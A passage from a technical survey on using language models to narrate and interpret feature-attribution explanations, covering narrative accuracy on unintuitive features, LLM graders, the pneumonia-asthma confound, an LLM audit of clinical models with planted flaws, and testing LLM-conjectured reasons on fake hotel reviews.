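| Language model | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
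| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

The two small models at the bottom copy numbers well but often get the direction wrong. That is the worst mistake when explaining an unintuitive feature, because the direction is the surprising part. Newer, stronger language models may make fewer of these mistakes, but organisations that write millions of narratives have a reason to use small, cheap ones.

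### Explingo's narrator and grader

A narrative can report every score correctly and still be long-winded or incomplete. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, built a system that also measures these qualities. Its narrator, GPT-4o, writes the text and can imitate the style of a few examples that the user supplies. Its grader, also GPT-4o, scores three qualities, and a formula scores the fourth:

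- Accuracy is 1 if everything the narrative reports matches the SHAP explanation, and 0 otherwise. Leaving something out does not count as an error.
- Completeness is 2 if the narrative gives every feature with its value and direction, 1 if some values or directions are missing, and 0 if a whole feature is missing.
- Fluency, from 0 to 4, is how closely the style matches the examples.
- Conciseness is 4 for a narrative within a set number of words per feature, falls steadily beyond that, and reaches 0 at twice the limit.

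Explingo multiplies accuracy by four and completeness by two, so each quality counts for up to 4 points and a perfect total is 16.

The grader matched human labels for accuracy on 96% of 50 test narratives and for completeness on 96% of another 50. Zytek and colleagues adjusted the grader's prompts on these same narratives until agreement passed 95%, so agreement would probably be lower on new narratives.

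With no style examples, the narrator scored a perfect 4.0 for both accuracy and completeness, but only 2.5 for fluency and 0.9 for conciseness. With five handwritten examples, fluency rose to 3.6 and conciseness to 3.7, but accuracy fell to 3.1. The best total was 15.0, with an average accuracy of 3.8, using one handwritten example and three that the system had generated and kept because they scored well.

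That average can't give equal weight to all nine datasets. In a breakdown of the two best settings, one dataset's narratives, about malware in PDF files, score 0 for accuracy, so an equally weighted average could be at most 3.56. The advantage of the generated examples is therefore uncertain.

The grader had no information about typical file sizes, so it may have given some PDF narratives low scores by treating phrases like "the larger file size" as errors. Including averages in the table, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues do, would easily fix this.

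In the other, more worrying case, a narrative reported that a lack of odour and broad gills made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous. This matched the scores of +0.15 and +0.06, but the grader marked it as inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made GPT-4o cautious about mushrooms. The grader may instead have been biased by the common assumption that a bad smell signals danger. If so, such a grader would tend to reject correct narratives about unintuitive features. Code that compares extracted signs with the table would not have this bias, although the language model that extracts them might.

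### More errors where the scores are surprising

Several experiments show that language models tend to replace surprising scores with expected ones. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order and sign of every score in their tables, so that, for example, scoring goals appeared to hurt a football team's chances of an award. A faithful narrative would repeat the reversed signs, but 15 to 31% of the signs in the narratives matched the original table, depending on the language model. Ordinary mistakes would account for about 4%. In data about school students, the language models most often restored the sign of past class failures, whose reversed effect is particularly hard to justify.

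Language models also contradict real scores, not just false ones like those in the tables, which they were arguably right to contradict. One narrative that He and Martens examined described a student's lack of family support as a disadvantage, although it had raised the student's predicted chance of passing.

Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In German loan data, three features sounded bad but counted in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no known savings and a "critical" credit history. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94% of the time. In data about Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that more experience goes with "stability and commitment".

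The error affected women more because 53% of the women had this amount of experience, compared with 26% of the men. GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of the women and 70% of the men. Hiding the employees' sex from the language model would not help, since the error depends on the years of experience.

Errors also arise because the narrative has to justify the outcome. All the narratives explained an unfavourable decision, and 86% of the sign errors presented a feature in the person's favour as a reason for that decision. The two small models made this error with more than half of the favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%. For a third of the students, all three features in the prompt favoured passing, although the prediction model predicted failure. Two of the language models then invented weaknesses, such as "you've faced challenges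 in the past" for students who had never failed a class.

These results mean that average sign accuracy is a poor guide to how well a language model handles unintuitive features. Anyone can guess, without reading the table, that "great" raises the probability of a positive review. If four in five features are like that, a writer who ignores the scores and follows common sense has a sign accuracy of 80% but gets every unintuitive feature wrong. Developers should measure accuracy separately on unintuitive features, which they can select with the zero-shot method of Qu and colleagues. If the language model does badly on these, a template is a safer way to report direction.

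### Revising narratives automatically

The checker can also send a faulty narrative back for correction. In the simplest system that He and Martens tested, one language model extracts the ranks, signs and values from the narrative, code compares them with the table, and the writing model receives only a list of which features have which kind of error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of narratives with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after a second. When five different language models extracted the information and voted on the result, one faulty narrative remained.

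Less capable writer models needed feedback that included corrections. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the writer, 14 faulty narratives remained when the feedback only named the errors, and 5 remained when it also gave corrections.

The checker that guided the revisions also counted the remaining errors. He and Martens manually inspected the narratives it flagged, but not the ones it passed. The earlier test with 60 shuffled tables suggests that it misses few errors, but a narrative based on a shuffled table probably contains several errors and is easier to catch than one with a single wrong sign.

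He and Martens then added a reviewer to make the text flow better, which undid most of the improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0% over two revisions, and 28 narratives still had errors. Sometimes the reviewer suggested grouping similar features, which broke the order of importance. It could also suggest reversing a feature's direction to fit common sense. An accurate description of an unintuitive feature will sound odd, so an editor who removes oddities will make it less accurate.

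### Restating a score and giving a reason

Even a narrative without errors may not help readers understand an unintuitive feature. Qu and colleagues argue that most narratives only paraphrase attributions, as in "The word 'problems' raised the prediction", without explaining why the feature is predictive.

Researchers who develop narratives would answer that narratives are meant to add context. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a text a "narrative" only if it links features to the decision through cause and effect, and call a text that only restates scores a "description". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instruct the language model to add reasons because it can draw on information about football or credit that is not in the table.

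Of the data scientists who commented on SHAPstories, six saw little added value, and one of them wrote that the text "mostly repeats the information from the plot". Five objected to assumptions that might be wrong, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts". Both complaints can be fair about the same narrative, because the sentences that restate the scores are safe but don't answer the question, and the added reasons that might answer it could be wrong.

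Readers can't tell from the scores which added reasons are right. Suppose again that 620 of the 1,000 training reviews with "problems" are positive. In one dataset this is because satisfied buyers write "no problems". In another, they write "solved all my problems" instead. If "solved" is too rare to be in the model's vocabulary and the datasets are otherwise the same once stop words are removed, a single-word classifier learns the same coefficients from both. The SHAP values are then the same too, as is any measure calculated from them. A narrative that gives the first reason is right about only the first dataset, but someone with only the table can't tell which dataset it came from.

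Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to judge the reasons with perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a sentence a lower probability. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers made 47 reasons unreasonable by hand, perplexity rose for all but five. But it did not reliably identify narratives based on reversed scores. For two of the four language models, the reasons in those narratives had lower perplexity than the reasons in normal ones, perhaps because the models had written natural-sounding justifications for the false scores.

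Perplexity would also be the wrong measure for unintuitive features even if it worked as intended. It measures how ordinary a claim sounds, but the true reason for a surprising pattern may be surprising too. "People who have had trouble with earlier products are easier to please" sounds ordinary, so it would probably score well.

Added reasons are still useful as hypotheses. A language model's explanation that "buyers mention problems to say they had none" gives someone a pattern to count in the training reviews, which the table does not. But readers may mistake the hypothesis for a result if its wording is as certain as that of the scores. A display could use a template to fill in the direction and rank, and mark any suggested reason as untested.

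### Language models as critics

Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, argue that fluent summaries hide uncertainty and inconsistencies, which makes people too ready to accept an AI system's output. They propose that language models should act as devil's advocates and challenge explanations instead of smoothing them over. Early results also suggest that narratives may not improve decisions. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that narratives did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, though the "readers" were language models.

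Suh and colleagues offer seven prompting strategies. One is to ask for alternative explanations, for example when LIME and SHAP rank different features first. Another is to ask how a small change to the input would alter the prediction. Others are to look for bias, point out the limits of the explanation method or question the user's assumptions. They did not test any of these strategies. They also cite research in which the designs that best reduced overreliance were the ones users liked least.

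A language model acting as a critic can invent things as easily as one acting as a narrator. One of the sample prompts has the model report that the "decision boundary is unstable", which it has no basis for saying unless someone has measured the boundary's stability and given it the result. A list of four possible reasons for "problems" is also no easier to check against the scores than a single reason.

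The proposal is more promising when the critic's objection leads to a test. In the wiper example, a critic could question the claim that the model recognised "no problems" and suggest deleting "no" from the review. The prediction would stay at exactly 73%, which would refute the claim. The test takes one run of the classifier, and nobody has to judge whether the narrative sounds reasonable.

### Do models' own explanations mention predictive words?

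Language models also explain predictions that they make themselves, without a table of scores. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, examined whether such explanations at least mention words that are known to be predictive. DeepSeek-R1 labelled film reviews (IMDB), news articles (AG News) and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies (WikiOntology), and explained each label. Patil also trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF weights for each task. For every text, this second model supplied the five words or two-word phrases that most supported a label and the five that most contradicted it. Patil then counted how many of them appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation:

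| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1's label | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Right | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Film reviews | Wrong | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| News articles | Right | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| News articles | Wrong | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| Short descriptions | Right | 51.5% | 12.0% |
| Short descriptions | Wrong | 30.2% | 21.1% |

Explanations of correct labels mention more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones than explanations of wrong labels do. Patil calls this pattern support-contra asymmetry. It also held with another type of linear classifier and with three or seven words instead of five.

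This asymmetry may come from how support was measured. Patil's general definition measures support for the label that DeepSeek-R1 chose, but the description of the experiment refers to the class that the linear classifier predicted. The two will often differ when DeepSeek-R1 is wrong. If the experiment used the classifier's class, words that "contradict" that class will often fit DeepSeek-R1's label in those cases. The same asymmetry would then appear even if DeepSeek-R1 always cited words that favour its own label, right or wrong.

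Patil stresses that the measure does not show whether the explanations are faithful to DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, because the predictive words come from a different model. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on news articles was only slightly lower after deleting the supporting words (84.8%) than after deleting random words (85.4%). But about 7% of its labels differed between the two conditions, so the words had some influence.

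Film reviews are the closest of the three tasks to product reviews, and the explanations for them left out most of the words that the linear classifier relied on. Some of those words may have been paraphrased, since an explanation that mentions "praise" doesn't count as citing "great". The percentages also count obvious and puzzling words together, so a language model could reach 28% by citing words like "great" and "awful" without mentioning any like "problems".

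## When the explanation needs knowledge from outside the data

Some features stay puzzling no matter how many phrases, counts and examples someone reads, because the data doesn't contain the reason for the pattern. The explanation then has to come from people who know how the data was produced or documents that describe the process.

### A test for missing knowledge

A researcher can show someone from the intended audience the words around the feature, its label share, and a random sample of examples with each label, then ask why the feature predicts the label. If that person can't explain it, the reason probably lies outside the material shown.

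For "problems", this material is enough, because most of the positive examples have "no" or "without" before the word.

The same material doesn't explain one well-known feature of a medical model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes models that predict whether a pneumonia patient will die. In these models, asthma lowers the predicted risk. A patient record has no surrounding words, but a reader can look at the other 45 features, which cover medical history, a physical examination, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray. The label share confirms that patients with asthma died less often, and sample records show their ages and blood values. None of this explains the pattern, because no feature records treatment. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia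 patients.

A doctor might guess this without seeing any data, so the test should also require readers to point to their evidence. They can point to "no" for "problems", but the records contain no such evidence for asthma. Readers can also fail because they overlook a pattern in the data, such as how often reviews give a hotel's full name. It therefore helps to ask whether a different reason would have produced the same data. If asthma drugs protected people from dying of pneumonia, for example, the records could look the same, so reading more of them would not show which reason is correct.

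"Fit" is an intermediate case. The examples show parts that didn't fit, but a reader needs experience of shopping to know that satisfied buyers rarely mention fit. People seldom offer this kind of reason. Of the 3,447 scenarios that participants in Qu and colleagues' user study listed to justify their judgements, only 56 concerned what a reviewer implies by mentioning something. One of these was "people don't tend to be happy if something just works".

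### Why the asthma pattern is real but dangerous

The pneumonia models come from a mid-1990s project to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

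The asthma rule came from a different method that learns readable rules. The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one coefficient.

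Some invented numbers show how the pattern can be both real and misleading:

| Patients | Share in intensive care | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths on an ordinary ward | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 90% | 6% | 25% | 7.9% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 5% | 12% | 11.3% |

Patients with asthma die more often at either level of care but less often overall, because most of them get the better care. A model that doesn't know the treatment learns the last column:

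$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma}) = \sum_{t} P(t\mid\text{asthma})\,P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},t)$$

Here $t$ is the level of care. The result, 7.9%, is correct as long as doctors keep treating asthma patients as they do now, so a hospital could use it to forecast next year's deaths. But if the hospital used it to decide who needs less care, $P(t\mid\text{asthma})$ would change and the prediction would no longer hold, because the risk for asthma patients on an ordinary ward would be 25%.

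The data are even less helpful for the real decision. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) describes the records as those of inpatients at 78 American hospitals. None of these patients stayed at home, so no model trained on the records can learn what happens to asthma patients who do.

The usual tests for artefacts would not detect the problem either. Patients from other hospitals would show the same pattern if those hospitals also gave asthma patients intensive care. The pattern would stop holding only after doctors began to act on it.

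Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term from the model or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it makes the model treat these patients as if they had no asthma, which in the invented example would still greatly underestimate their risk. Removing the feature and retraining could shift part of its effect onto related features, such as wheezing. Redrawing the term is safer, but the records can't show how high the risk should be, so that number also has to come from doctors.

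### Experts and written guidelines

Experts can explain both how hospitals treat patients and how staff fill in records. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of zero, and none has one between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues concluded that staff had apparently entered zero for every normal heart rate.

Expert explanations can still be guesses. In the same model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients get earlier and more intensive care, but would investigate before editing the model. Even the asthma effect may have a second cause, since people with asthma often seek care sooner (Caruana 2017). The records can't show how much each cause contributes.

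Written guidelines let many readers use what a few experts know. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, wrote six rules for spotting fake hotel reviews, based on published research. According to the rules, fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. They also contain more emotional words, verbs, superlatives, and words like "all" and "such" that come before an article. Genuine reviews contain more concrete detail, especially about space, with words like "small" and "bathroom".

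These rules are less independent of the model than they seem, because the research behind them used the same kind of linear classifier and mostly the same Chicago reviews. Most of the rules group the model's important words without explaining the pattern. None mentions city names, though Lai and colleagues suggest elsewhere that people who imagine a stay name the city instead of specific places.

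To test the rules, Lai and colleagues had 480 crowd workers judge 20 reviews each. Those who first read the rules were right about 60% of the time, significantly more often than those with no training. Seeing ten random examples with highlighted words helped about as much. The classifier was right 86% of the time. In a second experiment, letting people look up the rules while they worked did not significantly improve on highlighted words alone.

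Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest why examples were not enough. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why certain words were signs of a fake, and made up their own reasons to help them remember. Four of the 12 had also read the rules, so such general rules didn't prevent the confusion.

### Retrieved documents and tables

In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant material and gives it to a language model along with the question. A reader can then check the answer against that material, though how much this helps depends on what the material contains.

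Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024), in *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, built such a system for a model that classifies street scenes. What they call external knowledge is a table of the model's own predictions and importance scores. To get the scores, they remove one element of the image at a time, such as the cars, and record the new probability $p_i$:

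$$\text{importance}_i = \frac{p_{\max} - p_i}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

They report the result on a scale from 0 to 10. In one image, the model gave "parking lot" a probability of 52%. Removing the cars lowered it to 17%, the minimum, so cars scored 10. Removing the driveways raised it to 76%, the maximum, so driveways scored 0. Removing the fence left it at 52%, so the fence scored 4, because $(76-52)/(76-17)$ is about 0.4. A score of 4 therefore means no effect here, and 0 means the strongest evidence against a parking lot. A language model or its reader could easily misinterpret these scores.

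GPT-4 named all the expected causes in 32 of 42 test scenes, and GPT-3.5 did so in 10. But the table only contains information about the model. For the pneumonia model, the same system would retrieve the negative score for asthma but no information about intensive care.

To find the reason, the system would need hospital admission protocols or a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts such as "asthma is a reason for intensive care". General references may not be enough. A textbook might explain that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but that makes the pattern harder to explain unless another source describes how these hospitals treated patients with asthma.

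A language model can also answer from what it learned in training. Its training covers far more subjects than any prepared collection, but the answer comes without a source to check.

### How language models read additive models

Lengerich and colleagues used this built-in knowledge to search for surprising effects in generalized additive models. Such a model adds up a separate function of each feature:

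$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Logistic regression is the special case in which every $f_j$ is a straight line. In general, $f_j$ can have any shape, and people can examine its graph. The researchers used explainable boosting machines, which are additive models whose graphs consist of flat steps, so each graph is easy to write as a text list of ranges and values. In the pneumonia model, for example, age adds −0.467 to the log-odds of death for patients under about 50 and +0.503 for those over about 88.

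The whole pneumonia model came to 43,592 tokens, too many for the version of GPT-4 used, but no graph exceeded 2,345. The software therefore describes the task and the data to GPT-4, then gives it one graph at a time. GPT-4 describes each graph, notes anything surprising and writes a short summary. Finally, it receives all the summaries and ranks the surprises across the model.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, checked how well language models read such graphs:

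| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a graph that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also described 9 of 50 other graphs as only rising or only falling, though most of these nearly were.

A language model can read a value correctly and still misinterpret it. When Lengerich and colleagues asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 found the right step, +0.29, converted it into a probability and answered 57.2%. They call this correct, but 0.29 is only age's contribution to the log-odds. About 11% of patients in the data died, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.1. Adding 0.29 gives a risk of roughly 14%.

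GPT-4 flagged one surprise that resembles the asthma case. High creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, should mean a higher risk of death, but the model's predicted risk falls at very high levels. GPT-4 suggested that there might be too few such patients for a reliable estimate, or that they might receive more intensive care. A clinician rated the response as accurate and potentially useful. The first suggestion is easy to check by counting patients, but checking the second again requires information about treatment.

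Other items on the list are less convincing. GPT-4 called it surprising that the risk of death falls as blood pressure rises, because high blood pressure is unhealthy. But very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients, as Lengerich and colleagues point out elsewhere in the paper. Asthma, the source of the most famous surprise in these data, is missing from both of the lists they print. GPT-4 may never have received the asthma graph, since the lists contain only numerical measurements, but the lists don't show that the method can find that surprise.

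### Convincing reasons for false effects

A language model can explain an effect that doesn't exist. Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to list the surprises in a pneumonia model but didn't give it a model. It listed five, including a lower death rate among smokers, with ratings and explanations. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to interpret and offered only hypothetical examples.

Bordt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 describes the graph it receives or relies on prior knowledge. They trained a model to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, then swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male raised the chance of survival and called this counterintuitive. When they turned every graph upside down in a model of iris flowers, GPT-4 again followed the graphs, describing the flowers as having longer petals instead of shorter ones. These were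 single examples, but GPT-4 did better in them than the language models that changed signs back to the expected ones when writing narratives.

GPT-4 still gave the wrong reason for the swapped Titanic result. It suggested that other variables might be distorting the effect, but the researchers had changed the graph. "Other variables" or "more intensive care" can account for almost any surprising medical result, true or false. Giving a language model both the real graph and a reversed copy tests whether its reasons mean anything. If it justifies both equally well, its reasons are not evidence for either.

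A language model's training data may include the explanation of a famous case. The pneumonia data are private, but papers about them are public, so a language model that explains the asthma pattern correctly may be repeating the published answer instead of working it out. The asthma pattern is therefore a poor test of whether a language model can explain a new feature. Asking the language model for surprises without showing it the model to be explained, as Lengerich and colleagues did, gives some idea of what it would say anyway.

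### An audit with planted flaws

These small tests don't show how often a language model finds real problems or how often it raises false alarms. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) measured both by hiding known flaws in medical models.

The researchers used data from the International Stroke Trial, which has 25 features for each of 19,435 patients. For each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, they trained four models: a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They then made three copies of each of the eight models and planted a different flaw in each copy, which gave 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

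GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without being told which ones had flaws. In these 96 runs it had black-box access, meaning it could send the model data for invented patients and see the predictions, but could not see the model's internals. Its instructions were to look for problems of the same three kinds, with no mention of planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules in advance, and a program applied them.

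| Flaw | Change to the log-odds | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | Minus twice the factor's normal effect | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | +1 or −1 above some age, blood pressure or delay | 24 of 24 |

A change of −1 lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. Risk factors whose effect is reversed are the closest to unintuitive features. For example, being unconscious lowered the predicted risk in one model.

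GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%). The interval is wide because the three runs on each model always agreed, so there were effectively only 24 independent tests. It missed only the smallest reversal. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, it listed the planted flaw first.

Liu and Yang also wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24. They knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of ten risk factors whose direction is well established, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself. If experts can write such a list, a simple program can check for reversed factors without a language model.

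#### False alarms

The 96 runs reported 1,132 problems, and Liu and Yang checked them against the models:

| Result of the check | Steps | Wrong direction | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 378 | 22 | 34 |
| Present but too small to pass | 409 | 0 | 3 |
| True only for some patients | 50 | 29 | 0 |
| Not found in the model | 84 | 62 | 18 |
| Could not be checked | 0 | 43 | 0 |

Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps, with a median size of 0.15 on the log-odds scale, in the two kinds of model whose predictions move in steps anyway. In 15% of the reports the program could check, they found no trace of the reported problem. They identified these reasons for failure after seeing the results, and the threshold for passing, 0.25, is somewhat arbitrary.

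The results are worse for reports that a feature's effect contradicts medical knowledge, the kind that matters most here. Only 22 of 113 checkable reports passed, and at least 21 of those 22 were about the planted reversals. Of the remaining 92, at most one was right about the model's average behaviour. An explanation of such an effect would therefore usually be an explanation of something the model doesn't do for most patients.

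The order of the list helps only when the model has a large flaw. In 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, GPT-6 Astra still reported at least one problem. The first problem on the list passed the check in 6 of those runs, and in 11 it was not found in the model.

#### Unexpected relationships

GPT-6 Astra also listed relationships it flagged as unexpected. In the clean models, it named 601 that were not on the list of established risk factors. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. A standard statistical search produced 101 relationships, of which 28% held.

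Checking the relationships on the training data first removed most of this difference. Of the relationships that passed, 33% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30% of the statistical search's held in later patients. About two in three did not hold, so an unexpected relationship needs testing on new patients before anyone tries to explain it.

#### Black-box and white-box access

Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra white-box access to the two clean neural networks, which let it read their weights. The simpler formulas it wrote to describe the networks accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their log-odds with this access and 94.7% with black-box access. Reading the weights therefore added little to the description. It is unknown whether it would help find flaws, since neither network contained a planted one.

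The detection rate comes from one language model and one public dataset, and the flaws were large and of kinds named in the prompt. Subtler flaws, or kinds the prompt didn't mention, would probably be harder to find. The audit also didn't test whether GPT-6 Astra could give the right reason for an effect. The audit's main practical lesson is that a program can check each reported effect on the model before a doctor spends time explaining it.

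### How explanations change beliefs about causes

Readers may draw conclusions about the world even from an explanation that describes only the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in two experiments with 364 people in total, reported in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They used counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction.

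Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive clothes and an office plant. One group answered without hearing about any AI system. A second group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also received an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

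For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, which measures belief in a correlation. They also rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary, which measures belief in a causal effect.

In the first experiment, with 93 people, the explanations significantly raised the recommendations compared with both other groups. They did not significantly raise the expected correlation compared with the group that saw only the prediction. So the explanations seem to have changed beliefs about causes specifically. The overall effect was small, and it was not significant for the degree and the employment sector, which people already considered good ways to raise a salary.

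The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the three conditions with and without a warning. The warning stated that "AI systems learn correlations in data" and that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause it. For the group with explanations, it added that the explanations described correlations too. The warning significantly lowered this group's recommendations, to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. But the prediction alone also raised recommendations in this experiment, and the warning did not significantly reduce that effect.

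Attributions might mislead in a similar way, though Tešić and Hahn did not test them. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) argue that an explanation can draw someone's attention to a feature that conflicts with their beliefs and away from other relevant features, so that they give the conflicting feature too much causal weight. The study involved employment counsellors, some of whom saw SHAP values. If this argument is right, unintuitive features are especially likely to mislead.

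From a general warning, readers of the pneumonia model learn that asthma may not be what protects patients, but not what does. A more useful explanation would be: "In these hospitals, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. The model has no information about treatment. Doctors should not use its prediction to decide whether a patient with asthma can go home."

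## Generating a reason with a language model and testing it on data

A language model's suggested reason for a feature is a hypothesis, which anyone with enough labelled texts can test. In their hotel-review study, Qu and colleagues used a two-step method called conjecture-then-validate. A language model first conjectures phenomena, which are general patterns that might explain why certain words are predictive. The researchers then check whether these phenomena help to tell fake reviews from genuine ones. The method suits a word like "Chicago", which appears in ordinary-looking phrases in both kinds of review.

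### The hotel reviews

The 1,600 Chicago reviews cover 20 hotels. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) introduced the first 800, all favourable. For each hotel, the researchers took 20 five-star reviews from TripAdvisor and paid crowd workers to write 20 fake ones. The workers saw the hotel's name and website and had up to 30 minutes. The researchers excluded TripAdvisor reviews by first-time authors, which are more likely to be fake, and chose genuine reviews of about the same lengths as the fakes. A later collection added 400 genuine and 400 fake unfavourable reviews. The 480 reviews from the other three cities are also half genuine and half fake.

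People find it hard to tell the fake reviews from the genuine ones. Three students who read 160 of the Chicago reviews were right 53 to 62% of the time, while a classifier that used only single words was right 88.4% of the time. "Chicago" was already one of the strongest signs of a fake in this early work. One fake review that Ott and colleagues print mentions "the James Chicago Hotel" and ends with a promise to return to Chicago and to "the James Chicago", while the genuine review beside it calls the hotel "The James".

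### From 30 words to nine phenomena

Qu and colleagues started from the 30 words that had passed their stability check. The classifiers behind these words had an average F1 score of 0.88. The researchers gave the whole list to four language models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon's Nova Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt cast the model as an expert in deception detection and explained that the words predict genuine or deceptive reviews of Chicago hotels. It then asked for related "language phenomena or psycholinguistic patterns". The models saw no reviews and could propose as many phenomena as they liked. The researchers combined and reworded the answers into nine, shown here in shortened form with 29 of the 30 words:

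| Sign of | Words | Conjectured phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | small, large, quiet, bathroom, floor, breakfast | Checkable descriptions of the room |
| Genuine | location, street, river, Michigan | Specific places and landmarks |
| Genuine | rate, Priceline | Prices, booking sites and value for money |
| Genuine | reviews, helpful, us | Mentions of other reviews, or a wish to inform readers |
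| Fake | luxury, luxurious | Too much emphasis on luxury |
| Fake | hotel, Chicago, Millennium | General terms and well-known place or brand names |
| Fake | seemed, recently, definitely | Expressions of certainty, or vague references to time |
| Fake | husband, vacation, staying, experience | Family roles and a staged story |
| Fake | food, towels | Lists of amenities without detail |

Some of these explanations fit their words better than others. "Seemed" hardly expresses certainty. "Helpful" may have nothing to do with informing readers, since hotel guests often write that the staff were helpful. "Millennium" could refer to a hotel or to Millennium Park, and a park is the kind of landmark linked to genuine reviews in the second phenomenon. Reading the phrases around these words would settle such questions, but the language models were given only the list of words.

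The phenomenon for "Chicago" mostly describes the words again. The reason comes from Qu and colleagues, who explain that fake reviews promote the hotel's brand by giving its full name, including the city.

The language models may also have reproduced published findings from their training data. Ott and colleagues had reported several of these patterns in 2011, and Lai and colleagues later included them in their six rules. As with the asthma pattern, a good answer about a famous dataset is weak evidence that the method will work on a new one.

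### Do the phenomena help a language model?

In the first test, the same language model classified all 1,600 Chicago reviews twice, once without help and once with the phenomena in its prompt. Qu and colleagues reasoned that real patterns should improve its answers and that invented ones could mislead it. In the table, precision is the share of reviews called deceptive that really are fake, and recall is the share of fake reviews that the model finds. The last column follows from these two figures. Each cell gives the result without and then with the phenomena:

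| Language model | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Reviews called deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1, 67.8 | 86.0, 82.7 | 36.1, 44.9 | 336, 434 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.9, 69.6 | 76.8, 75.3 | 48.4, 58.4 | 504, 620 |
| Nova Pro | 55.1, 59.6 | 68.0, 76.0 | 19.4, 28.1 | 228, 296 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9, 66.0 | 81.0, 80.3 | 36.3, 42.4 | 358, 422 |

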